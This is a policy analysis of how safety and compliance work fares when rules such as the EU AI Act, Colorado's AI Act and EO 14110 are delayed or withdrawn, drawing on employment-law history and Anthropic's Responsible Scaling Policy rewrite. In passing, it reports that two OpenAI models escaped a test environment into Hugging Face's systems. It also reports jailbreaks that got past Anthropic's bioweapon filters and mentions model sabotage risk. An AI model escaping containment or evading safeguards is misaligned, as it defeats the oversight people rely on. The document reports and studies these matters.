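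The AI Office used its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of the models with the greatest potential for harm received extra questions about their additional duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients and covered both the safety of advanced models and compliance with copyright and transparency rules.

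The pressure had grown in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

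These duties can serve as a rough comparison group. All five of the largest developers issued new or revised safety documents in the months before the deadline that held, and the regulator was asking questions within weeks of it. Law firms told their clients to revise their plans for the duties whose deadline moved. These events fit the idea that firm deadlines sustain work, but the two groups of duties also differed in other ways that could explain them.

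Readiness is probably the most important difference between the two sets of duties. Developers of general-purpose models had a Code of Practice to follow from July 2025, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because the preparations were behind, so companies might have done less work on those duties even if the date had held. The general-purpose duties also bind relatively few companies, and the largest are rich and had been testing their models for years under their own frameworks. One central office enforces the general-purpose duties, whereas national authorities, many of which barely existed in early 2026, were supposed to enforce most of the rest.

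Keeping a deadline also doesn't guarantee much work beyond paperwork. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before EU regulators, describes supervision during the first year as very cooperative. Mätzler says the AI Office now mostly expects developers to have assessed which rules cover them, drafted documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Only the Code's safety chapter, or an equivalent, would require a developer to test a model.

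### When it pays to wait

Surveys may never settle how many companies stopped work, but the incentive to stop is easy to work out. Suppose a company can do its compliance work now or wait to see whether the date moves. If it waits and the date moves, it saves an amount S. If it waits and the date holds, it loses L, through rushed work, fines or products it cannot sell. With a probability p that the date moves, the expected gain from waiting is

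pS − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(S + L).

If S is €1 million and L is €4 million, to use illustrative numbers, waiting saves money on average only if the chance that the deadline moves is above 80%. On average, the company loses €1.5 million by waiting if the chance is 50% and gains €500,000 if it is 90%.

The formula uses the managers' estimate of what lawmakers will do, not what the law currently requires, so a credible rumor can stop work even though the law hasn't changed. If managers put the chance of a postponement at 30% and then see the Commission itself propose one, they might reasonably raise their estimate to 85%. At that estimate the company should stop work, eight months before the law changes. A vaguer rumor that raised the estimate only to 60% wouldn't change this company's decision, though it might change the decision of a company with less to lose.

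A company's potential loss depends heavily on enforcement. If L is €1 million, the threshold falls to 50%, and if L is €250,000, it falls to 20%. A company that looked at the state of national authorities in March 2026 could reasonably have doubted that anyone would inspect it in August. The missing authorities therefore encouraged companies to wait, because they made a postponement more likely and a missed deadline less costly.

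The risk of waiting also depended on timing. A company that needed six months to prepare could do nothing until early February 2026 and still meet the August date. Until then, waiting had little downside, so even a modest chance of delay justified it. After that, each month of waiting made it harder to finish on time. The EU institutions reached a political agreement only in May, less than three months before the deadline. Both Cooley and CADE had warned that the old duties could take effect as written if the talks ran late. A company that waited for certainty therefore took a real risk, although it happened to work out.

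A DIGITALEUROPE estimate cited by Verdantix gives a sense of how large S might be. It puts the cost of certifying one high-risk system at over €200,000, plus about €100,000 a year for staff. DIGITALEUROPE is an industry group, so its figures may well be high. On those numbers, a company that only postpones its work by 16 months saves about €133,000 in staff costs and still pays for certification later. A company that uses the extra time to launch under the grace period may never have to pay for certification at all, so the grace period makes waiting more attractive than a simple postponement would.

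Companies already doing the work have much less reason to stop. One that has spent €900,000 of its €1 million can save only the last €100,000. If missing the date would still cost it €4 million, waiting makes financial sense only when a postponement is about 98% certain. Being nearly finished might reduce that loss and so lower the threshold, but only a tenth of the work would be left to stop. A company also saves almost nothing from a change in the law if it would do the work anyway because customers ask for the results or its own policy requires the tests. If the EU did postpone the general-purpose model duties, the largest developers would probably continue the testing they did before the AI Act. The work most at risk would be what they added only for the law, such as OpenAI's early research on harmful manipulation.

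Companies that wait for a delay can also help bring it about, because a company that has not prepared gains more from a postponement than one that has, and so has more reason to lobby for it. This may not have decided the outcome in the EU, since the official reasons for the Omnibus concern standards and governments. But a legislature that lets doubts about a deadline linger will tend to face stronger demands to move it.

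### Colorado's law never took effect

Companies had even more reason for doubt in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, and it also required annual impact assessments. The governor began calling for changes to the law as soon as it was enacted, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

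The law was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026, according to Mondaq. In 2025, after competing reform bills had failed, legislators agreed at the last minute to delay it to 30 June 2026. The governor set up a working group that October, and it proposed a replacement in mid-March 2026. Meanwhile, xAI challenged the law in court. LawFuel reports that the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, and that a judge suspended enforcement three days later. The legislature then passed the replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The governor signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect.

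Colorado postponed its law once and then repealed it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but still requires companies to disclose their use of AI and keep records. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The attorney general has until the same day to issue rules on what companies must disclose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Companies might therefore not learn the details of the disclosure duty until it takes effect.

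A company that prepared its impact assessments for February 2026 did work that Colorado never ended up requiring. The assessments may have helped it find some discrimination in its systems, but they brought no legal benefit. A company that ignored the law until May 2026 faced no penalty. Nobody has published figures on how many companies did either. Still, any compliance manager who watched this has reason to think further postponements are more likely, including of the EU's new dates. A postponement can therefore weaken later deadlines even if legislators intend to keep them.

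### Executive Order 14110

The US federal government went further in January 2025 and removed a set of duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few if any models had reached at the time. Developers had to describe their training plans and how they protected model weights, and share the results of red-team tests.

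In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have turned this into quarterly reporting, but it never finished the rule. The Republican Party's platform had promised in July to repeal the order, so companies deciding whether to build a reporting system had an unusually clear warning that the requirement might not last. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term.

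Government testing of AI models continued after the revocation ended the reporting duty. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed voluntary agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, examine their models before and after release. The new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That September, both companies described how government testers had found weaknesses in their systems, which the companies then fixed.

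The contrast is less striking than it looks because the order had required developers to report their test results but had not generally required them to run tests. A company could keep its whole testing program after the reporting duty ended, and the largest developers had their own frameworks that called for tests. The voluntary agreements also appealed to both sides because the companies got help from specialists with access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and the government got an early look at new models. But the government lost its right under the order to see results from developers that did not want to share them.

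## What other industries did when rules were delayed or withdrawn

The changes to AI law are too recent to show whether safety work lasts for years after the pressure behind it eases. American employment law has a much longer record. The federal government gave employers new duties in the early 1970s, cut back enforcement in the 1980s and withdrew one of its main rules in 2025. Researchers measured what employers did at several points in this period.

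### Offices that outlived enforcement

Three federal laws, on workplace safety (1970), equal employment opportunity (1972) and pensions (1974), drove the early changes. None of them required employers to open a new department, but many employers did. Dobbin and Sutton (1998), in *The Strength of a Weak State*, surveyed 279 employers in California, New Jersey and Virginia to find out when each had set up offices for personnel, benefits, health and safety, and equal opportunity between 1955 and 1985. The first equal-opportunity offices in the sample appeared in 1968, and 40% of the employers had an office or a designated officer by 1985.

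Dobbin and Sutton think employers opened these offices because the law was unclear. It banned discrimination without defining it, and the courts kept changing their positions on hiring tests and quotas. Employers worried little about this in the 1960s, when penalties were rare. But discrimination suits rose from several hundred a year in the early 1970s to more than 5,000 by the end of the decade, and managers wanted someone on staff who could follow the rulings and show a court that the company was making an effort. Personnel specialists encouraged this, and sometimes exaggerated the risk of a lawsuit to win resources.

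After 1981 the Reagan administration told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to bring fewer cases. It also reduced safety inspections and halved the staff of the office that oversaw affirmative action by federal contractors. If employers did compliance work in proportion to the threat of punishment, we would expect them to have opened fewer new compliance offices.

Dobbin and Sutton tested this by estimating the rate at which employers without an office created one. Their model has the form

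rate = exp(a + b + effects of the employer's characteristics)

where b depends on the period and equals zero before the relevant law. Exp(b) is therefore the number of times faster that a baseline employer created an office in a later period than before the law. The baseline employer is in an industry such as banking or printing and has neither a legal office nor an employment lawyer on retainer. For equal-opportunity offices, b was 1.91 in 1972–80, which gives a rate about 6.8 times as high. The table converts the other estimates in the same way.

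| Type of office | From the new law to 1980 | 1981–85, after the enforcement cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 8.1 times | 7.8 times |
| Equal opportunity | 6.8 times | 4.6 times |
| Benefits | 3.9 times | 3.9 times |
| Health and safety | 1.7 times | 5.3 times |
| Labor relations (no major new law) | 0.7 times | 1.2 times |

The figure of 1.7 for health and safety and both figures for labor relations are statistically indistinguishable from no change. The rate for equal-opportunity offices fell somewhat after 1980, but the uncertainty in both estimates is much larger than the difference between them. Only a handful of employers abandoned any given type of office they already had.

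Dobbin and Sutton's explanation is that specialists found new reasons for their offices. Management journals recommended the offices as protection against lawsuits in 1975 and as good management by 1985. Specialists recast affirmative action as "diversity", which they said would help a company design and sell its products. They said safety programs would win workers' loyalty and push companies to replace old equipment. Managers at one textile company documented the productivity gains from automation that reduced cotton dust, which persuaded executives to support it. When Reagan tried to end affirmative action enforcement, many business leaders objected.

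*How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (Kelly and Dobbin, 1998) describes how enforcement in the 1970s led employers to hire antidiscrimination specialists, who then supported the programs from inside each company. It distinguishes this internal support from the specialists' work through their profession to promote the business case. A company might still employ people who want a program to continue but whose arguments no longer persuade its executives.

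The evidence that offices survived is stronger than the evidence about why. Dobbin and Sutton inferred the new reasons largely from management journals, which show what specialists were arguing but not what persuaded a particular employer. They also found that, over time, fewer characteristics predicted which employers would open an office. Fifteen of the estimated effects were statistically significant before the laws, six in the 1970s and one after 1980. This fits their view that all sorts of employers had come to see the offices as normal. But the last period covers only five years, which by itself makes effects harder to detect.

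Reagan also left the Civil Rights Act in place, so an employee could still sue. The 1980s are therefore evidence about weaker enforcement, which is a milder change than repeal. Having an office also doesn't prove that much work went on in it. Dobbin and Sutton cite earlier research in which the average corporate affirmative action office had fewer than two employees, and they acknowledge that some employers cut their programs or raided pension funds once enforcement weakened.

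### Whether hiring changed for good

Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, required larger federal contractors to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities at least in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Companies regularly gain and lose federal contracts, so the rule starts and stops applying to individual employers even when it doesn't change. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) used this turnover to study hiring at workplaces between 1978 and 2004.

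Five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the workplace was last a contractor, and the effect was still visible more than a decade after the rule stopped applying.

Miller found little evidence that the effect lasted because these employers expected to become contractors again. Former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as workplaces that had never had one, and the effect lasted just as well whether or not a workplace won another contract.

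Miller's preferred explanation is that the rule made employers invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as trained personnel staff, job tests and relationships with schools. An employer that has already paid for these has good reason to keep using them. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and Miller could not rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their beliefs about Black workers after hiring more of them.

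Court-ordered hiring plans for police and other law enforcement agencies had a similar result. In *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, Miller and Segal (2012) found that the plans raised Black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and that the gains did not erode in the fifteen years after the plans ended. However, the Black share of employees stopped growing, whereas it kept rising at the former contractors Miller studied.

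*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a later US Census Bureau working paper, used a design based on Miller's with data from 2000 to 2014. When companies won federal contracts in those years, neither the hiring nor the employment share of any minority group changed. This differs from Miller's result, but the periods barely overlap, so both could be right. If so, the rule had stopped producing new work well before the government withdrew it. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason, since even in 2004, a busy year, the government reviewed only about 1% of the workplaces covered.

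### The retreat from diversity programs

After George Floyd's murder in 2020, large companies promised to do more about discrimination and hired thousands of people to do it. By early 2023 US companies employed more than 20,000 people in diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) jobs, more than twice as many as five years earlier, according to OPB (2025). No new federal law required these jobs, so in that respect they are more like the safety teams that AI companies hired under their own policies than like the equal-opportunity offices of the 1970s.

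The number of DEI jobs started to fall well before the federal government turned against DEI programs. HR Dive reports counts of these jobs by the workforce data company Revelio Labs for the Russell 3000, an index that covers most large and mid-sized US listed companies. The number rose from about 6,000 at the start of 2017 to a peak of a little more than 13,000 in July 2022. It later fell to just under 11,000, still far above the 2017 level.

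In 2025 President Trump rescinded Executive Order 11246, which ended federal contractors' duty to keep affirmative action plans, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC aims to kill rule on voluntary affirmative action plans* explains. The Justice Department also started using the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors over some of the DEI programs they had built, as Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy describe in *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges and its Impact*. In April 2026 the department announced that IBM had settled for more than $17 million without admitting liability. The allegations went back to 2019 and included tying executives' bonuses to demographic targets.

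Companies responded first and most visibly in what they wrote. Delikat and colleagues at the law firm Orrick counted references to diversity in the annual reports of S&P 500 companies. Fox News (2026) reported how many Fortune 500 companies took part in a voluntary index run by the Human Rights Campaign Foundation, an LGBTQ rights group. A Conference Board report covered by HR Dive also looked at whether companies disclosed that a board committee oversaw diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

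| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 annual reports that use "DEI" or a similar term | 90% (2024) | 8% (early 2026) | Delikat and colleagues |
| S&P 500 annual reports with any diversity disclosure | 97% (2024) | 55% (early 2026) | Delikat and colleagues |
| Fortune 500 companies taking part in the equality index | 377 (2025) | 131 (2026) | Fox News |
| DEI jobs at Russell 3000 companies | Just over 13,000 (July 2022) | Just under 11,000 | HR Dive |
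| S&P 500 companies disclosing board oversight of DEI | 72% (2024) | 79% (2025) | HR Dive |

The term "DEI" almost disappeared from annual reports, but the number of DEI jobs fell by only about 15% from its peak. That count may not capture the latest cuts. Disclosed board oversight increased. HR Dive reads this as companies becoming more careful about what they said in public without abandoning the work, but directors may also have been monitoring a new legal risk.

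*What the midterms could mean for workplace DEI programs* (Parisi, 2026) reports that IBM, Target, Meta and Johnson & Johnson did end decades-old workplace equality initiatives. But *DEI Isn't Dead* (Hill, 2026) reports that 80% of US organizations remain committed to workplace inclusion. That figure measures only stated commitment.

The retreat doesn't refute Dobbin and Sutton's main finding. Companies may well continue work after a government stops enforcing the rule behind it, but drop the work if the government penalizes it. An employer that kept its equal-opportunity office in 1983 risked little more than the cost of running it, but a contractor that keeps demographic bonus targets in 2026 risks a fraud case.

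It does count against their stronger claim that new business reasons had freed the work from dependence on policy and that "transcendental economic laws" now sustained it. The business case didn't protect many DEI programs once keeping them became legally risky. Investors and customers don't seem to have forced companies to retreat. CBS News' *DEI policies brought no financial penalty for companies that kept them* describes a study that detected no effect from either group on companies that kept their programs.

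Specialists had given training and recruitment a business purpose, but for most employers, formal affirmative action plans remained a way to comply with the law. CWC's *EEOC Moves To Rescind 1979 Affirmative Action Interpretive Guidance* (2026) notes that most employers with such plans for women and minorities adopted them to comply with Executive Order 11246 or with state and local rules.

It may become hard to find out how much hiring changed. J. J. Keller reports that the EEOC wants to stop collecting the workforce data that Miller used, and *DEI in Transition* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) found that fewer companies were publishing such data themselves.

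The federal program that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorism lost its legal authority in July 2023, when Congress let it expire. The agency that ran the program said its inspectors had found at least one security gap in more than a third of their inspections. The lapse ended the mandatory inspections, which were the best way to learn whether plants kept up their defenses. Repealing AI reporting duties would likewise make it harder to see what companies did next.

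### Extensions with conditions

American railroads are a more encouraging case. After a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people in 2008, Congress required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous chemicals. The system brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a stop signal or goes too fast.

By 2015 the railroads had spent billions of dollars, but most were far from finished. Some warned that they would stop carrying passengers and hazardous chemicals rather than break the law. That October, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. A railroad could get up to two more years, but only if it had installed all the equipment and met other milestones by then. Railroads also had to report their progress to the Federal Railroad Administration. On 29 December 2020 the agency announced that the system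 was operating on all 57,536 miles of track the law covered.

Railroads finished installing positive train control five years late. During the delay, in December 2017, an Amtrak train took a curve in Washington State far too fast and derailed, killing three people. Investigators concluded that the system would have prevented the accident.

When the EU delayed its rules for medical devices, it attached conditions. Manufacturers with certificates under the old rules originally had until May 2024 to get new ones. In March 2023 the EU extended this to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, because the organizations that certify devices could not keep up. To use the extra time, a manufacturer generally had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a certifier by September 2024. The Digital Omnibus, by contrast, moved the dates for high-risk AI whether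 or not a company had begun to prepare.

Railroads, like the largest AI developers, are few, rich and closely watched. But positive train control was a single system on a fixed network, and officials could count the miles left. Testing AI models has no such end point, because every new model needs to be tested. A legislature that wanted to extend an AI deadline on similar terms could still require companies to show that they had hired evaluators or completed certain tests.

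### What helped work outlast a rule

**Sunk investment** has good support. Miller favors it as the explanation for the lasting change in hiring, and it gave railroads a reason to finish a system they had already largely paid for. But it protects only work that is cheap to continue. Anthropic's automated method for finding jailbreaks might survive a change of policy because the company has already built it and can run it again cheaply. A team that designs new tests for each generation of models is more like the DEI staff, because the company has to decide every year whether to keep funding it.

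**Staff with a professional stake** have a more mixed record. Specialists seem to have helped equal-opportunity offices survive the 1980s. Employers in a personnel association were also more likely to open such offices, although companies already interested in the subject may have been more likely to join. But having thousands of DEI professionals did not prevent the later cuts. HR Dive reports that only 7% of those who left a DEI role kept working in DEI. Revelio Labs found that 38% stayed at the same company in another function, so some of their knowledge may have stayed too. A safety researcher moved to product development could have a similar influence, but raising objections would no longer be their job.

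**Demand from outside the government** probably mattered in the 1980s, when employees could still sue even though the government was bringing fewer cases. In 2026, employers face conflicting outside demands. Delikat and colleagues note that a coalition of 16 state attorneys general has defended many DEI practices, while federal agencies and other states attack them. AI suppliers whose customers send them risk questionnaires could face a similar conflict if an equally important customer objected to the safeguards.

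**Belief that the rule will return** is the least supported explanation for why work continued after a rule stopped applying. Miller tested it directly and found that it did not explain why hiring kept changing. The explanation is more persuasive when lawmakers postpone a rule but keep the requirement, as Congress did with train control. The railroads still had to meet a deadline and report their progress. After Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, some consultants told Parisi that companies might revive their DEI programs. One of them, Lily Zheng, warned that this could bring "a flood of shallow commitment" from executives who did not want to change how their organizations worked. An AI company that expected a safety law to return might similarly restore its published promises before it rebuilt its team.

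Unclear rules can also lead companies to do lasting compliance work, but apparently only when breaking the rules is risky. American employers built permanent offices because they faced lawsuits over poorly defined duties. They had paid much less attention to equally vague duties in the 1960s. This suggests that uncertainty about what violates SB 53 could lead AI companies to hire more compliance staff if California brings cases. If it brings none, that uncertainty gives them little reason to do more than publish a framework.

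## How Anthropic's scaling policy created work, and why its pause commitment was dropped

No law required Anthropic to publish its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and nobody outside the company could fine it for failing to follow it. The policy still led to much safety work, and no other internal commitment has left such a detailed record. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its pause commitment.

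The fullest account of the work the policy created and of its rewrite is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Karnofsky led the rewrite and writes that the views are his own, not Anthropic's. He has reasons to defend the new policy, since he spent about a year pushing for it, works for the company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But he criticizes the old policy more bluntly than the company does, and Anthropic's dated records back up some of what he describes.

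### What the policy was for

The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and later wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He lists three original goals for the policies. The first was to push companies to prepare safeguards, because a company that had called a safeguard necessary would be embarrassed not to have it ready. The second was to try out practices that laws could later require, and the third was to help companies and governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous. He says that a substantial voluntary pause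 was never a core goal, and that these three goals did not depend on one.

### How ASL-3 turned into filters

The ASL-3 deployment standard mainly addressed the risk that people with modest skills and resources would use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It required models to withstand persistent attempts to get help with this. Karnofsky says Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, the models that filter weapons-related requests and answers, largely because the policy put pressure on them to meet this standard.

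Anthropic had a plan well before it needed the filters. Its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026), still carries the design it published in October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3. The design had four layers:

1. Access controls would give most users the standard safeguards, and let vetted partners work under looser ones.
2. Classifiers would score each request and answer in real time, updating the score as the model wrote.
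3. A slower check would use a cheap model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
4. A response process would look for new jailbreaks, patch them and retrain the classifiers.

In Karnofsky's view, much of the policy's effect came from coordination rather than research. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude, keep them fast and cheap, and adapt those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decided who deserved an exemption. Partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous.

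If six teams each have an 80% chance of doing their part, and the chances are independent, all six will do it only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). One neglected part can let a determined user get past the filters. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some teams would have made the filters a priority, and protection would have been weak.

The policy gave these teams a shared goal that the company had publicly announced. It also gave them a single coordinator, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who met regularly with staff from many departments and took part in decisions that could weaken the filters. Karnofsky advised the officer, and teams asked him what the standard required of them.

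When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed the safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that gathering everything in one place exposed the biggest weaknesses. Afterward, when someone proposed a new exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the report's next update. This helps protect safeguards with little burden, since staff can still weaken them but have to justify doing so.

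Karnofsky's central claim, that Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the policy, is hard to test. Anthropic agrees with him, but it is not a neutral source. Some other companies have since built similar filters. They may have copied Anthropic, as the company suggests, or the technology may have been developed anyway. The October 2024 plan is the best evidence for the claim because it ties the filters' design to the standard before the filters existed. Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" that the filters were worth all the effort spent on them.

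It is also unclear how much protection these safeguards give. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that anyone can get past basically any model's safeguards with about ten hours of effort. Another commenter objected that Habryka's main example involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 filters did not cover at the time. A member of the team behind that example agreed, and added that the team had later found a general way past the biological filters in roughly 40 hours of work, which Anthropic had patched. Forty hours of skilled work is a real obstacle for a novice but a small one for a group that would spend months on a weapon.

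Anthropic also left one large gap in its filter coverage. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap lasted 11 months and that the company disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The added danger was probably limited, because contractors are a much smaller and more traceable group than the public. But the policy's main achievement was supposed to be getting every part of the company to run the filters, and the gap meant it had not fully done so.

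### Mixed results in security

ASL-3 also included a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Karnofsky credits the policy with a concerted push that built up Anthropic's security capacity faster. Much of that push went into a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave the company's systems at once. Because weights are very large, these limits make them slow to steal and the thief easier to catch.

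He considers those limits a reasonable bet but is not sure that protecting weights deserved so much of the security team's attention. He worries that the company neglected what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all kinds of attack.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard required, so for at least part of the push they were working toward different goals. Some thought it required preventing even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky calls unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover theft by such insiders, and he believes Anthropic probably met that version even without the data limits. Anthropic settled the matter in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, with a revision that excluded sophisticated insiders.

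### Requirements out of reach

According to Karnofsky, the next levels did much less good. Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and perhaps filters that such attackers could not defeat. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defenses that fast without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting model use so severely that it would amount to a pause.

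He describes two kinds of damage, the first of which was to planning. ASL-3 had been urgent and concrete, while ASL-4 was "daunting and abstract". The company could gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope it would not have to meet the standard soon, but neither approach gives a team a target for next month.

The policy also damaged risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require the company to stop or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he did not want it to keep working under that pressure.

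According to Anthropic's log, on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's first threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and rested on more subjective judgments than it would like. Because of that doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy did not require one. The entry supports both Karnofsky's description of the problem and the critics' suspicion that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment shortly before it might have had to honor it.

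Anthropic could also have eased the pressure by letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky does not discuss that option, but he explains why the new policy requires little outside review. He says that few organizations have the expertise, that many people in AI safety have personal ties to Anthropic's staff, and that a careless reviewer could do harm that the company could not easily respond to without revealing secrets. These difficulties are real, but they also leave Anthropic judging its own models.

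### Karnofsky's test for a good target

Karnofsky concludes from this history that a forcing function works well when its goal is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A robustly beneficial goal is one that should still look like a good use of effort if circumstances change. The table applies his test to the old policy's main goals.

| Goal | Ambitious | Achievable | Robustly beneficial |
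|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that resist jailbreaks (ASL-3) | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | Uncertain |
| Weight security, leaving out skilled insiders (ASL-3) | Not very | Yes | Uncertain |
| Weight security, including skilled insiders (ASL-3) | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Defense against state-backed attackers (ASL-4 and above) | Yes | Not close | Not if it requires Anthropic to pause alone |

He thinks the old goals failed the test because he and others had worked backward from what would make the risk low, without asking what a company could do. He had expected companies to object to impossible requirements and revise the policies often, but people treated the first version as sacred. In his analogy, a runner goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the world record.

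The test is sensible management advice, but it gives up targets derived from the risk, which outsiders could use to judge how far a company is from being safe. A company could meet every target it chose for being achievable while its models became more dangerous each year. Karnofsky accepts this. He never thought voluntary policies could keep the risk low, and he wants the most risk reduction available for a given burden on the business.

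### What version 3.0 changed

The previous edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes this division in the July 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

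| If models can … | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of such weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security against state-level thieves |
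| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the models will not do so |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Complete the main Roadmap projects and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that state-backed users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

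The middle column describes planned work, and the right-hand column describes a standard of safety. Anthropic expects to meet some of the industry standards itself, but it no longer promises to stop if it can't.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and that Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs. Both commitments depend on detailed knowledge of competitors' unreleased models, which Karnofsky acknowledges is very hard to get. He says this part of the policy mostly signals intentions.

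Version 3.0 added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets dated goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding and publicly grades itself on. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the danger from all its public models and from internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and disclose noteworthy lapses in its safeguards. If its case for going ahead relies largely on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve the report.

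Williams and Freund of GovAI point out that Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but did not lower any existing ones. At ASL-4, the old policy would have required security against theft by states, which the new policy only recommends to the industry. Anthropic also dropped a promise to produce an "affirmative case" for safety once models could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

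### Anthropic's reasons

The first of Anthropic's three reasons for dropping the commitment is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but it cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but evidence this uncertain did not.

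Anthropic's second reason is the political climate. In early 2026 it saw governments favoring competitiveness and growth, with little federal interest in safety. The third is that no company could meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cites RAND, a research organization, which found that SL5, the top security level in its report, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 loosely, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

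RAND's finding supports only part of the third reason, because it concerns SL5. According to Williams and Freund, the old ASL-4 security standard corresponded to SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky and Habryka both believe SL4 was also out of reach in the time available, and they may be right, but the quotation does not establish this.

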